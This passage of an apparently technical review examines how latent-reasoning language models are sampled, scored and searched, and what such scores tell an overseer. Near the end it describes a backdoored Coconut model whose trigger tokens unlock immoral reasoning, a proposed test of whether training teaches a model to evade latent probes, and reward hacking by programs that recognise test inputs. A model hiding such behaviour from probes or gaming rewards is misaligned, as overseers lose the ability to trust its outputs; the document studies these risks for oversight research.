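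To find out why the scorers chose so badly, Wang and colleagues tested them as classifiers on 3,014 new trajectories. When the process reward model classified a latent thought as good, it was right 41.6% of the time (its precision), while 28.2% of all the thoughts were good (the base rate). The outcome reward model had a precision of 39.1% against a base rate of 18.5%. Both scorers had therefore learned something, but rejecting every thought would have been more accurate than using the process reward model, at 71.8% compared with 63.0%.

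The researchers trained both scorers on equal numbers of good and bad examples, which tends to make the scorers approve too many examples when good ones are rare. That error alone would not harm best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but the 122 missed problems show that the order was often wrong too.

The labels may be part of the problem. A hard label counts a latent thought as a pass if any rollout succeeds, so with ten rollouts, a thought with a one-in-ten chance of success still passes 65% of the time. The training data also included few problems with both a right and a wrong trajectory. Five trajectories gave an average of only 1.32 distinct answers, so at least 68% of the training problems contributed a single trajectory. The scorer could lower its training loss on those problems by learning which questions are easy, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers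 to the same question.

### The geometry of right and wrong thoughts

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the vectors. They compared latent thoughts labelled correct and incorrect on isotropy, which ranges from 0 when the vectors vary in only one direction to 1 when they vary equally in all directions. Correct thoughts scored 0.0134 and incorrect thoughts 0.0130. Sparsity, which is high when a few entries dominate a vector, was 0.21 for correct thoughts and 0.22 for incorrect ones.

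Correct and incorrect trajectories were almost as alike when measured whole. Wang and colleagues measured how far the six thoughts spread around their centre, how sharply the path turned, how similar neighbouring thoughts were and how directly the path ran from start to finish. Only the spread differed by more than chance would explain, at 19.8 for correct trajectories and 19.4 for incorrect ones, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations.

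These measurements describe the shape of each group, and two groups can have the same shape while lying far apart. A two-dimensional map of the vectors gives more direct evidence. It showed right and wrong thoughts thoroughly mixed, and the only visible clusters separated the first vector of each pair from the second. But reducing 768 dimensions to two can lose a direction that a trained scorer could use.

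Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity to Coconut's training, which does not reward the model for keeping good and bad reasoning apart. They propose adding such a reward, for instance by training the model to distinguish correct trajectories from incorrect ones. If they are right, the difficulty may not apply to every model that reasons in vectors.

### Replacing thoughts with noise

A scorer has little to work with if the latent thoughts do not affect the answer. Wang and colleagues checked this by blending each thought with Gaussian noise:

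new thought = ratio × noise + (1 − ratio) × old thought

With no added noise, five dropout samples covered 39.2% of problems. Coverage was 38.7% at a noise ratio of 0.2 and 34.8% at 0.4, then fell quickly to 20.3% at 0.6 and 12.6% at 1.0, where nothing of the original thought remained.

The model can therefore solve some problems without any information from its latent thoughts. The fall from 39.2% to 12.6% is weaker evidence that it uses those thoughts to reason about the other problems, because nothing in the network's training resembled this noise. Coconut on pure noise did worse with five attempts than GPT-2 does with one when it answers immediately (16.5%), so the noise probably disrupts the model as well as removing information. Other interventions test the role of the thoughts more directly.

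The small effect at a ratio of 0.2 helps explain why the samples are so alike. Wang and colleagues point out that the latent thoughts use few of their available dimensions, so mild noise mostly changes dimensions that don't matter.

### Dropout and Gaussian noise compared

You et al. tested two samplers on more models. One used dropout, and the other added Gaussian noise with the same spread σ in every direction. Besides Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, they tested CoLaR, a one-billion-parameter model that compresses its reasoning by a factor set in the prompt and determines when to stop.

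Coverage rose with the number of samples under both methods, with diminishing returns. Dropout gave higher coverage at nearly every sample size. Coconut and CODI had almost the same coverage at 64 samples, although CODI was clearly better with one. You et al. tuned the noise to maximise coverage at 64 samples, which makes the curves somewhat optimistic, but they report that one fixed setting for each type of model did nearly as well.

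Those settings vary widely. The GPT-2 models worked best with dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3 and the Llama models with 0.01 to 0.03. A later paper, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, tested Coconut on a one-billion-parameter Llama with a dropout rate of 0.1, which is above that range. Without noise, the model solved 21.2% of GSM8K problems. With noise, coverage was only 24.6% with eight samples but 38.1% with sixteen. On average, each additional sample should add no more coverage than the one before, so the large gain from the last eight samples implies that a single noisy run was right at most about 13% of the time. The noise must therefore have spoiled many runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

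You et al. (2025) measured this trade-off directly. They defined diversity as the average of 1 − cos(h, h′) over pairs of latent thoughts at the same step, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A pair scores 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. As the noise increased, coverage rose and peaked at moderate diversity. It then fell sharply with dropout but held up better with Gaussian noise.

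You et al. explain the difference with maps of two questions, one easy and one hard. Dropout pushed the latent thoughts together in particular directions, which could move them toward a distant right answer on the hard question but away from a nearby one on the easy question. Gaussian noise scattered them evenly around the undisturbed thought. This explanation is consistent with the curves, but two questions are too few to show that the pattern is general.

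*GTS*, from the same research group as Wang and colleagues' paper, separately tests whether stronger noise finds better reasoning. It compares the best of 32 noisy runs with a run without noise, measuring the change in the log-odds of the correct answer's first token. On Coconut, a dropout rate of 0.1 raised the log-odds by 1.09 on average, roughly tripling the odds. A dropout rate of 0.5 changed the model's answers far more but lowered the log-odds by 0.87, so even the best of 32 noisy runs was typically worse than the run without noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 raised the log-odds by 0.34.

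Ordinary token sampling on a GPT-2 that writes its reasoning raised the log-odds by 9.94. It produced a substantial gain on 62% of problems, compared with 61% for mild dropout on Coconut, so the gains from sampling words were larger but about as frequent. They were probably larger because the final answer usually follows directly from the last written step. Replacing "3 × 12 = 34" with "3 × 12 = 36" can take the right answer from very unlikely to nearly certain, and mild dropout seldom has such a large effect.

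### Larger models, measured by coverage

In a 2026 revision, You and colleagues extended the dropout test to three more models. These were Latent-SFT, with about one billion parameters, and two versions of Render-of-Thought, with two and four billion, which learn their latent thoughts from images of written reasoning. With 16 samples, coverage on GSM8K rose from 44.5% to 64.9% for Latent-SFT, but only from 23.3% to 25.7% for the smaller Render-of-Thought and from 37.5% to 39.7% for the larger one. The benefit of noise evidently depends on how a model learned to reason in vectors, and it did not increase with size among these models.

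On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the four-billion-parameter model went from 20.3% to 22.0%, a gain of only eight or nine problems. You et al. present this as evidence that their framework generalises to larger models and complex mathematics. However, the 22.0% figure is coverage, and they don't report the accuracy of selected answers for these models. Without a scorer to find the additional right answers, a user would see no improvement.

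### Scoring candidates against each other

The latent reward model, a scorer that You and colleagues built for Coconut, differs from Wang and colleagues' scorer mainly in its training data. For each training problem, they drew eight trajectories with dropout and ran 128 rollouts from every latent thought, for a total of 6,144 rollouts per problem. They discarded problems on which all the trajectories were right or all were wrong. The label y is the soft one, the share of successful rollouts, so it distinguishes a thought that succeeds one time in ten from one that always succeeds.

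The usual loss for a process reward model asks of each thought separately whether it is good. You and colleagues instead compare all N candidates at the same step. If the scorer gives candidate n the score r(n), its share of the total is

p(n) = exp(r(n)) / Σₘ exp(r(m)), summed over all candidates m

and the loss is −Σ y(n) · ln p(n), added up over candidates and steps. Suppose there are four candidates at step three, and that 75%, 25%, 0% and 0% of their rollouts succeed. If the scorer rates them all equally, each has a share of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If it gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the shares become 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the loss falls to 0.74. The only way to reduce the loss is to rank the candidates for one question better. Learning that the question is easy achieves nothing.

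You et al. rank complete trajectories by adding up the scores r over the steps. Adding the logarithms of the shares instead would give the same order, because the denominator is the same for every candidate at a given step.

This loss trains the scorer only to compare candidates for the same problem, which is a drawback for an overseer. Adding 100 to every candidate's score leaves all the shares unchanged, so training gives the scores no fixed zero and no common scale across problems. A score of 3 on one question can belong to a worse trajectory than a score of 1 on another. Uesato and colleagues cut errors sharply by withholding answers with low scores, but this scorer provides no threshold for doing so, and it picks the best of eight trajectories even when all eight are bad.

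### Best-of-N, beam search and voting

You et al. compared three ways of using the samples, each with the same amount of compute. With a budget of 16, majority voting and best-of-N use 16 complete trajectories, and beam search uses a beam of four with four continuations of each. They tested the methods on GSM8K, GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers), and MultiArith (an easier set of arithmetic problems).

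Accuracy rose with the budget on all three sets, and both methods that used the scorer beat majority voting. Beam search, the only method here that changes the reasoning while it is under way, matched best-of-N on GSM8K and MultiArith but did worse on GSM-Hard. You et al. suspect that errors in the early scores made it drop good trajectories too soon. Step-by-step selection had already shown this weakness in text.

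They then removed parts of the method one at a time, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with the full scorer | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Each thought judged separately | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Labels from the final answer only, no rollouts | 30.7 | 6.0 |
| Untrained scorer | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Majority voting | 33.6 | 6.1 |

The paper gives N as 8 samples in the text describing the test but 32 in the caption. The rows are still comparable with one another, but if N was 32, the same gain took four times as much sampling compute.

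Choosing with an untrained scorer should be close to choosing at random, so 28.9% is roughly the accuracy of a single noisy run. The full scorer adds 6.5 percentage points, so it can tell latent trajectories apart. But the same Coconut model solves 34.0% of the problems without noise, which means most of that gain only makes up for the accuracy lost to dropout. The net improvement over a single noise-free run is 1.4 points.

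### Why the two studies disagree

The two results hardly differ on the most practical comparison. Wang et al. gained at most 2.3 points over one noisy run, and less over the undisturbed model, which did slightly better than a noisy run. You et al. gained 1.4 points over the undisturbed model. The gains over majority voting were 1.2 points for Wang et al. and 1.8 for You et al. Wang et al. considered their result a failure compared with the coverage they had hoped to reach, while You et al. considered theirs a success compared with voting and with weaker versions of their own scorer.

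The real part of the difference probably comes from the training signal. The scorer built by You and colleagues was no better than voting when it judged each thought separately, as Wang and colleagues trained theirs to do. Comparing candidates for the same question added 1.9 points. The vectors therefore contain some usable information about which trajectory is better, and the usual training recipe misses part of it. Neither group tried the other's labels, models and noise levels together, so we can't say how much each contributed.

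Neither method comes close to the accuracy that the coverage would allow. With four samples, You and colleagues' Coconut produced at least one correct answer for 46.7% of GSM8K problems, but their scorer reached only 34.5% accuracy. When they let the number of latent thoughts vary between four and six, accuracy rose from 32.4% for the undisturbed model to 33.8% with four samples and only 34.0% with sixteen.

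Selection among written solutions can recover much more. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a text model with 1.3 billion parameters that solved 68.2% of GSM8K problems by itself and 81.5% when a verifier of the same size chose among its solutions. Coverage with 32 samples was 94%, so the verifier closed about half the gap between 68.2% and 94%. Wang and colleagues' best scorer closed about a fifth of the corresponding gap. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training, but it suggests that something besides the general difficulty of ranking solutions limits the latent scorers.

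### The comparison with written reasoning

In an appendix, You et al. compare Coconut with two other versions of GPT-2, one that writes out its reasoning and one that answers immediately. The figures are for GSM8K, with the number of decoding steps given relative to answering immediately.

| Method | One run | Best-of-4 | Coverage with 4 samples | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | not reported | 22.3% | 1 |
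| Coconut | 34.0% | 34.5% | 46.7% | 6 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | not reported | 50.7% | 30 |

With four Coconut samples and their scorer, You et al. reached 34.5% accuracy, more than eight points below the 42.9% of a single written solution, using compute of 24 against 30. They write that Coconut with parallel sampling outperforms written reasoning with less compute, but this holds only if one compares Coconut's coverage, 46.7%, with the written solution's accuracy. Someone who can use the larger amount of compute would get more right answers by having GPT-2 write one solution, and could also read it.

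Coconut is faster than writing out solutions. On one graphics processor, a single latent run took 0.05 seconds and a written solution took 0.40. Drawing 32 samples took 1.7 seconds with latent runs, including scoring, and 9.8 seconds with written solutions. An overseer could therefore draw about six times as many latent samples in the same time, which could make latent sampling worthwhile if selection improved. With the present scorers, extra samples add little accuracy.

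### A judge made from the model it judges

A model can judge written solutions that a different model produced, and *TinyGSM* includes pairs in which the generator and verifier differ tenfold in size. But a latent thought is expressed in the internal coordinates of the network that produced it, and the same numbers would have no particular meaning in another network. Wang and colleagues explain that they therefore had to build both reward models on Coconut itself. You and colleagues also started their scorer from the trained Coconut model.

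This makes an overseer less independent. Suppose Coconut tends to treat the earlier pen problem as taking 8 pens out of every box. A scorer that starts from the same weights processes the problem through the same layers and may make the same mistake, in which case it would approve the faulty trajectory. Training on an answer key can correct such errors on the kinds of problems in the training set, but there is less reason to trust the correction on other kinds.

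The scorer is also harder to maintain. If a developer retrains the reasoning model, its internal coordinates may shift, and the scorer may need new rollouts and training. The developer can at least try an existing text verifier on the retrained model's output.

Wang and colleagues state the restriction as a design premise but did not test it. A network can in principle learn to translate another network's vectors, and later work on larger models has tried a scorer built on a different model. Even if the translation succeeded, an overseer would get a score from a second model but no account of what the first model was thinking.

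### The limits of small models and arithmetic

These experiments show that noise can lead a latent model to correct answers it otherwise misses, and that a scorer can learn to rank good latent trajectories above bad ones. Small models are enough to show that both are possible, since one working example of each is sufficient.

These small-model experiments are a poor guide to how well the methods would work on a strong model. The four-billion-parameter Render-of-Thought solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems in one run, while *FLEx* (2026) reports scores between 76% and 86% for ordinary text models with three to four billion parameters. A stronger latent model might form clearer intermediate results that are easier to score, or it might pack more information into each vector and make scoring harder. Size alone does not determine how well latent reasoning works, since Coconut did worse on the one-billion-parameter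 Llama than on GPT-2, an older model about a tenth as large. You et al. also tried AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Coverage rose there too, but from a very low level, which they attributed to both the small models and the immaturity of latent reasoning.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to label because each problem has one numerical answer, so a program can check millions of rollouts. Legal arguments and plans of action have no such answer to check against, and without written steps, a person cannot supply labels by reading the reasoning.

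Most importantly, both groups trained and tested their scorers only on whether trajectories lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues could ask annotators to look for faulty steps in written solutions with correct final answers, but nobody can check a trajectory of six vectors this way. When a latent reward model picks a trajectory that ends in 28 pens, an overseer can't tell whether the reasoning was sound or contained two errors that cancelled out.

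## Larger-model experiments: scoring and searching latent thoughts

The scorers built for GPT-2 achieved only a small part of the gain that sampling made possible. Experiments on models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters have produced larger gains, although they differ in what they score and when.

### Reading reward from a looped model

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) used Huginn-3.5B, the looped model that Geiping and colleagues trained. Its repeated block starts from a random vector, so Du and colleagues changed the random seed to get different trajectories for the same question. Each trajectory consists of the 32 hidden states the block produces as it repeats. For most datasets, they drew five trajectories per training problem and labelled each by whether it led to the right answer. They then trained a separate two-layer transformer to predict the label from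 the hidden states.

The classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random correct trajectory higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The reported AUC was 0.99 on SVAMP (simple word problems), 0.88 on GSM8K, 0.81 on MBPP (Python problems) and 0.67 on CommonsenseQA. These figures overstate the classifier's ability because they compare trajectories from different questions. On SVAMP, the model's samples were all wrong for 454 of the 1,000 test problems and all right for 486, so a classifier that had learned only which questions the model usually answers correctly would score well.

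Choosing among samples for one question is a harder test. Latent Thinking Optimization draws N trajectories, gives each a score r between 0 and 1, and selects trajectory i with probability

p(i) = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The algorithm picks one of the N trajectories at random, accepts it with probability exp((rᵢ − r_max)/β), and otherwise picks again. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, it selects the three trajectories about 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. As β approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N. Du and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a larger β protects against errors in the scorer, but they also beat the base model with β = 0.001, which is almost pure best-of-N. They prove that accuracy is at most √(4ε/β) below what a perfect scorer would give, where ε is the largest error in any score. At β = 0.1, this bound is informative only if every score is within 0.025 of the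 truth.

With 20 samples per problem, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | One run | Majority voting | Latent Thinking Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic (variants of GSM8K) | 26.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 |
| SVAMP | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| MBPP | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.9 |

The gain on SVAMP is small because coverage was only 54.6%. Only 60 problems were mixed, with both right and wrong samples. The method solved about 52 of these, compared with about 31 for a single run, so the scorer can distinguish good trajectories from bad ones for the same question. Running the block 16 times instead of 32 raised the number of mixed problems to 136, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 37.8% to 43.4%. Du and colleagues suspect that longer runs lead to overthinking. A simpler explanation is that Huginn's design makes different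 starting points converge as the loop continues, which leaves fewer alternatives to choose from.

The classifier averages hidden states over every token of the output, so it can score an output only after the model has finished writing it. On GSM8K, the last ten tokens alone gave an AUC of 0.86, and the first ten gave 0.74. The classifier is therefore closer to an outcome reward model that reads activations than to a model that scores individual steps. It also works on ordinary text models if their layers are used in place of loops. On GSM8K, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 78.4% to 85.9%, compared with 80.1% for majority voting.

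### Rewarding every loop during training

A reward can also shape a looped model's weights. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, trained the two Ouro models, for which earlier attempts at reinforcement learning had brought little improvement. The standard method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and gives each an advantage

A = (r − mean r) / (standard deviation of r)

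where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable. Ouro can produce a next-token distribution after each of its four loops, although it samples only from the last. GRPO therefore acts directly only on ln P⁽⁴⁾, the log-probability of the token after the fourth loop. Williams and Tureci's method, RLTT, replaces this with a weighted sum over the loops,

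ω₁ ln P⁽¹⁾ + ω₂ ln P⁽²⁾ + ω₃ ln P⁽³⁾ + ω₄ ln P⁽⁴⁾

where the weights add up to 1 and come from Ouro's own estimate of when to stop. Suppose the token "36" has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 after the four loops of a successful answer. GRPO directly raises only the 0.9, while RLTT raises all four.

RLTT and GRPO trained the models on the same mathematics problems. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on MATH-500 with RLTT and 79.0% with GRPO, and solved ten of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME with RLTT and five with GRPO. Its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 51.2% with RLTT and 42.5% with GRPO, while the smaller model averaged 46.0% and 41.7%. On the science questions in GPQA, the larger model scored 38.4% with RLTT and 19.7% with GRPO, even though it had trained only on mathematics.

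Much of the improvement comes from shorter answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens on MATH-500, RLTT scored 78.4% and GRPO 42.4%. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens narrowed the gap, with RLTT at 89.8% and GRPO at 80.8%. On GSM8K, GRPO with 3,072 tokens scored 93.9%, about the same as RLTT with 512 tokens (94.0%).

Despite the paper's title, RLTT bases the reward only on the final answer and spreads it over the loops without evaluating the reasoning in any of them. It may even make oversight harder for someone who reads the text, because the trained model settles on answers in earlier loops and writes less. Sampling-based oversight of the written answers remains possible, since coverage kept rising as Williams and Tureci drew more samples.

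### A 7-billion-parameter scorer for a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation*, Bitan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) score latent thoughts before the model writes anything. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, translates programs between CUDA and OpenMP, two systems for running code on many processors at once, or from serial code into either. It has no training in latent reasoning, and its weights stay fixed. A matrix calculated from its word embeddings converts each last hidden state into a vector that the model can take as its next input.

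To collect training data, the researchers run the model for six latent steps. At each step they keep the original hidden state and make two copies with Gaussian noise (σ = 1.4) added to every entry. The model then writes a complete program from each of the three states. A program earns 0.30 if it compiles and 0.25 if it runs. The remaining 0.45 depends on further checks, which can include behavioural tests, similarity to a reference translation and a rating by the language model GPT-5-mini. The average score of the three programs becomes the label for the latent thoughts up to that step.

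The scorer is a different model, Qwen-Coder-7B. Llama's hidden states have 8,192 entries and the scorer takes vectors of 3,584, so a small trained network, the adapter, converts the states to the scorer's size. Bitan and colleagues first train the adapter and the layer that outputs the score, then the whole scorer. To translate a new program, they generate eight branches at each of twelve latent steps, and the scorer picks the one to continue. The 96 scorings add less than two seconds to a run of about 146 seconds.

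The experiment covered 76 translations. A program counted as valid only if it compiled, ran and behaved like the reference. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | First attempt | After up to three repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without latent steps | 14.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama fine-tuned for the task | 33.5 | 36.0 |
| Latent steps, no scorer | 32.9 | 36.4 |
| Latent steps, random branch | 27.3 | not reported |
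| Latent steps, branch chosen by scorer | 42.1 | 45.2 |

The scorer raised the share of valid programs by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 15.8), or seven more programs out of 76. Five of the seven came from translating serial code into OpenMP. Choosing branches at random did worse than adding no noise, so most of the noise must be harmful. In a separate test with three branches to choose from, the scorer found the best one 36.3% of the time, against 32.1% for random choice. It was better at avoiding damage, picking a branch at least as good as the original 79.2% of the time, against 66.9% for random choice. The labels may partly explain the scorer's weakness at finding the best branch, since each label averages over three branches and so measures how promising that region is more than which branch is best.

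Bitan and colleagues also sampled eight complete programs and used a text scorer trained on the same reward to pick one. This gave 25.0%, and a perfect choice among the eight would have given only 36.8%. The result suggests that early steering can reach programs that sampling whole answers misses. It doesn't prove that latent scoring beats text scoring, because the two sets of candidates came from different sampling methods.

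The code-translation scorer was built on a model from another family, with a tenth of Llama's parameters, and it still learned to use Llama's hidden states. Scorers therefore don't always have to be built on the reasoning model itself, although Wang and colleagues believed theirs did. Using a different model gives an overseer some of the independence of a separate judge, since the scorer does not share Llama's weights and the mistakes built into them.

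The scorer is still less independent of the generator than it would be with text. The adapter learns what the vectors mean from Llama's rollouts, and Bitan and colleagues did not test whether the scorer transfers to another generator. Llama's hidden states may also be unusually easy to translate, because the model learned to turn them into words. Coconut's training allows its latent thoughts to drift further from anything words could express. An outside overseer would also need access to the hidden states, which companies rarely provide through public interfaces.

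### Tree search

The code-translation method keeps one branch at each step and cannot return to a branch it has dropped. You and colleagues' beam search keeps several but has the same restriction. Monte Carlo tree search can go back. *Latent Visual Diffusion Reasoning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which concerns visual reasoning, describes its four stages. The search selects a promising branch, adds a new continuation, estimates its value with a rollout, and passes the result back to every earlier point on the path. To decide which branch to follow, a common rule picks the one with the highest value of

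average reward + c · √(ln N / n)

where N counts visits to the parent, n counts visits to the branch, and c controls how much the search explores.

This rule assumes a finite set of branches. When n is zero, the second term is infinite, so the search tries every new branch before it revisits an old one. With continuous vectors, each draw of noise creates a new branch, so a search that followed the rule literally would never get past the first step. The designer therefore has to fix the number of branches at each point, and the outcome depends on whether those few differ in useful ways. Li and Tao (2026), in *LiTS*, found that when a text model has infinitely many possible actions, the diversity of its proposals limits tree search more than the quality of the rewards does. Latent noise may make this problem worse, since two numerically different vectors can lead to the same reasoning.

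Full tree search over a language model's latent thoughts remains largely untried. The closest design with detailed results is in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026). It uses the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver from a family with as few as seven million parameters, which repeatedly refines a latent state and an answer. A small extra output, trained to decide when to stop, estimates the probability q that the current answer is correct.

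Corbett and colleagues run several copies of the model on one puzzle and add noise to each. After every step, they multiply each copy's weight by q raised to the power β. With β = 0.25, the multiplier for a copy with q = 0.9 is 1.7 times the multiplier for one with q = 0.1. When a few copies hold most of the weight, the algorithm duplicates them and drops the copies with little weight. At the end, it returns the answer of the copy with the most weight.

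On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 98.0% without retraining. The method solved 85.9% of the puzzles that the ordinary model failed, and coverage was 86.0%, so the guide found nearly every available solution. On a set of four kinds of pencil puzzle, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 77.9%. On hard mazes it did not rise, although the copies contained enough right answers for a gain of nearly five points. The stopping estimate was almost the same for every copy, so the algorithm could not use it to choose among them. An overseer can detect this failure without knowing any answers by measuring how much the scores vary. However, widely varying scores don't guarantee good choices, because a scorer can be confident and wrong.

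These puzzles are very different from language tasks, and the model does its own scoring. Still, the result shows that repeated selection over latent states can recover nearly all the available solutions when the noise keeps those states close to sound reasoning and the scorer is good.

Some latent models appear to search on their own. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes models that explore several candidate trajectories at once. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, decoded one model's leading answer to multiple-choice questions at each latent step. The model backtracked from an early leading answer in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. An overseer could watch this kind of search but could not choose which branches it follows.

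### What a rollout-trained score certifies

*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) defines the value of a latent thought in a way that makes the meaning of these scores exact. It holds the question x and the latent context s fixed, samples answers y, and takes the expected reward:

μ(s) = E[R(x, y) | x, s]

The average reward of M sampled answers estimates this quantity. If the true value is 0.5 and M is 8, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. More rollouts reduce that error but do not change what μ measures.

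Even a perfect scorer trained this way would return only μ. It would give the same score to two latent thoughts with the same chance of success, even if a person would reject one of them for containing errors that cancel out, as in the pen problem.

The gap matters more when a model can get a high reward in an undesirable way. A latent thought might lead to a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. If the reward came only from those tests, the thought would earn the highest possible label. Bitan and colleagues anticipated such shortcuts and, for some programs, compared the values of important variables in the translation with those in the original. This check improves the label, but it still examines the finished program rather than the reasoning behind it.

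The value of a latent thought also depends on which model continues from it, and normally only the model that produced the thought can do so. The score therefore estimates how well this model will do from that point on tasks like those in training. This helps catch wrong answers, but an overseer should not treat a high score as approval of the reasoning.

### Labels that could replace human judgement of steps

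One alternative is to decode the latent thoughts into words and have someone judge them. Du and colleagues decoded Huginn's states on single-digit arithmetic. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top candidate was 6 after 32 and 48 loops and 7 after 64, so the intermediate result appeared before the answer. For (8 − 2) + 2, the top candidate was still 6 after 64 loops, so a reader can see that the calculation stopped halfway. Williams and Tureci describe LSRL, a training method by Ren (2025) that decodes Huginn's intermediate states and has GPT-4.1 nano grade the text. LSRL raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.27 points. This comes closest to human step labels, but it depends on the decoded words reflecting what the model goes on to use.

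Written criteria are another possible source of labels, and they could cover qualities of finished answers other than correctness. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that compares two written responses against a list of criteria and reasons in vectors. It matched a judge that writes out its assessment (averaging 69.0% against 68.1% for the eight-billion-parameter versions) and was at least six times faster on the four sets the researchers timed. Changing one criterion shifted the judge's preferences, and replacing its latent trajectory showed that the vectors carried the change. The judge reads text, so it cannot assess another model's latent thoughts unless something decodes them first. Its own reasoning is also hidden, although a separate interpreter can reconstruct parts of an assessment.

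The code-translation study gives some evidence that judgement adds information to execution results. When Bitan and colleagues trained the scorer only on whether programs compiled, ran and passed checks, 26.8% of translations were valid, which is worse than using no scorer. Training it only on the similarity measures and GPT-5-mini's judgements gave 29.4%, and training it on both kinds of signal gave 42.1%. Execution results alone probably didn't distinguish enough between failed programs.

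A third kind of label comes from behaviour. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on 10,000 social situations with moral and immoral lines of reasoning, and added two trigger tokens. T sets off immoral reasoning, and O lets that reasoning affect the answer. With T alone, 91.7% of answers were moral, but with both tokens, 87.6% were immoral. Ramjee could therefore label a latent state by what the model does when O is added, without interpreting any vectors.

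Ramjee then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with O alone. Ramjee tested them on distinguishing T alone from no trigger, where the answers look much the same. Accuracy was 89.4% at the first latent thought and fell to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model forming an immoral plan early and then suppressing it. But the training and test comparisons both differ in whether T is present, so the probes may be detecting traces of the trigger token, which could also fade over six steps. Training with one trigger and testing with another would help to separate the two explanations.

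### Scores under strong optimisation

A scorer that works on ordinary samples can fail when a search or training run selects for high scores. Choosing one of 20 samples, as Du and colleagues do, makes any kind of trajectory at most 20 times as likely as it is in a single sample. Selecting repeatedly can have a much larger effect. Choosing one of eight branches at each of twelve steps can make a particular trajectory up to 8¹², or about 69 billion, times as likely as it would be with random choices. With that much selection, an overseer cannot assume that a one-in-a-million trajectory will stay rare.

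Bitan and colleagues saw no sign of this problem. Accuracy rose from 32.9% with one branch to 35.5% with three and 42.1% with eight. But they measured valid translations, which is close to what the scorer had learned to predict, so that figure would not show whether the search favoured some other fault. Du and colleagues suggest training the reasoning model directly on latent rewards, which would apply far more optimisation pressure. They also acknowledge that their labels cover only correctness and may miss safety and helpfulness.

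None of these studies trains a model against a latent scorer and then checks for bad behaviour that the scorer misses. Ramjee's model would suit this test, because the second trigger reveals what the latent state would do. A researcher could train the model to give moral answers and low probe scores when it sees T, and then add O. If the answers were still immoral, the training would have taught the model to evade the probe without removing the behaviour.

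## Training experiments: models that draw each latent thought from a learned distribution

Most of the searches described so far chose among branches created by adding noise to networks that had never learned to use it. In 2026 several groups instead trained networks to output a probability distribution over the next latent thought and draw the thought from it, without using words or other discrete symbols. If this learned randomness produces real alternatives, an overseer can choose among them without going back to tokens.

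### How to draw a vector and score the draw

The usual design adds a small network that takes the current hidden state and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the next latent thought. The model then sets each entry to μ + σε, where ε is a random number drawn separately for each entry from a standard normal distribution.

Reinforcement learning then has to know how much more likely an update has made a given draw. Take a latent thought with a single entry, and a sampler with mean 0 and spread 1. It draws 1.0, which leads to a right answer, and −0.5, which leads to a wrong one. An update moves the mean to 0.2 and leaves the spread alone. The likelihood ratio is

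p_new(h) / p_old(h) = exp([(h − μ_old)² − (h − μ_new)²] / (2σ²))

For the draw of 1.0, this ratio is exp((1.00 − 0.64)/2) = 1.20, and for −0.5 it is exp((0.25 − 0.49)/2) = 0.89. The update made the successful thought 20% more likely and the unsuccessful one 11% less likely. Standard algorithms stop rewarding a change once the ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch of samples can't change the model too much.

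The overall ratio for a real trajectory is the product of thousands of these ratios. Six latent thoughts of 768 entries each contain 4,608 entries. Moving every mean by a hundredth of its spread typically puts the overall ratio between 0.4 and 1.6, so updates have to be very small.

A Gaussian also has only one peak. In the pen problem, a model that writes its steps can give "3 × 12" and "12 − 8" a probability of one half each. A Gaussian centred between the vectors for these two steps would mostly draw vectors that correspond to neither. It can reach both only if its spread is wide or later steps magnify small differences.

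### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Latent Thought Flow*, from June 2026, uses Gaussian thoughts and lets the model decide after each one whether to stop, with a learned probability s. The density of a trajectory is the product of the densities of its thoughts, the probabilities of continuing after each earlier point, and the probability of stopping at the end. Every trajectory has a reward

R = (c + g) · exp(−0.03·T)

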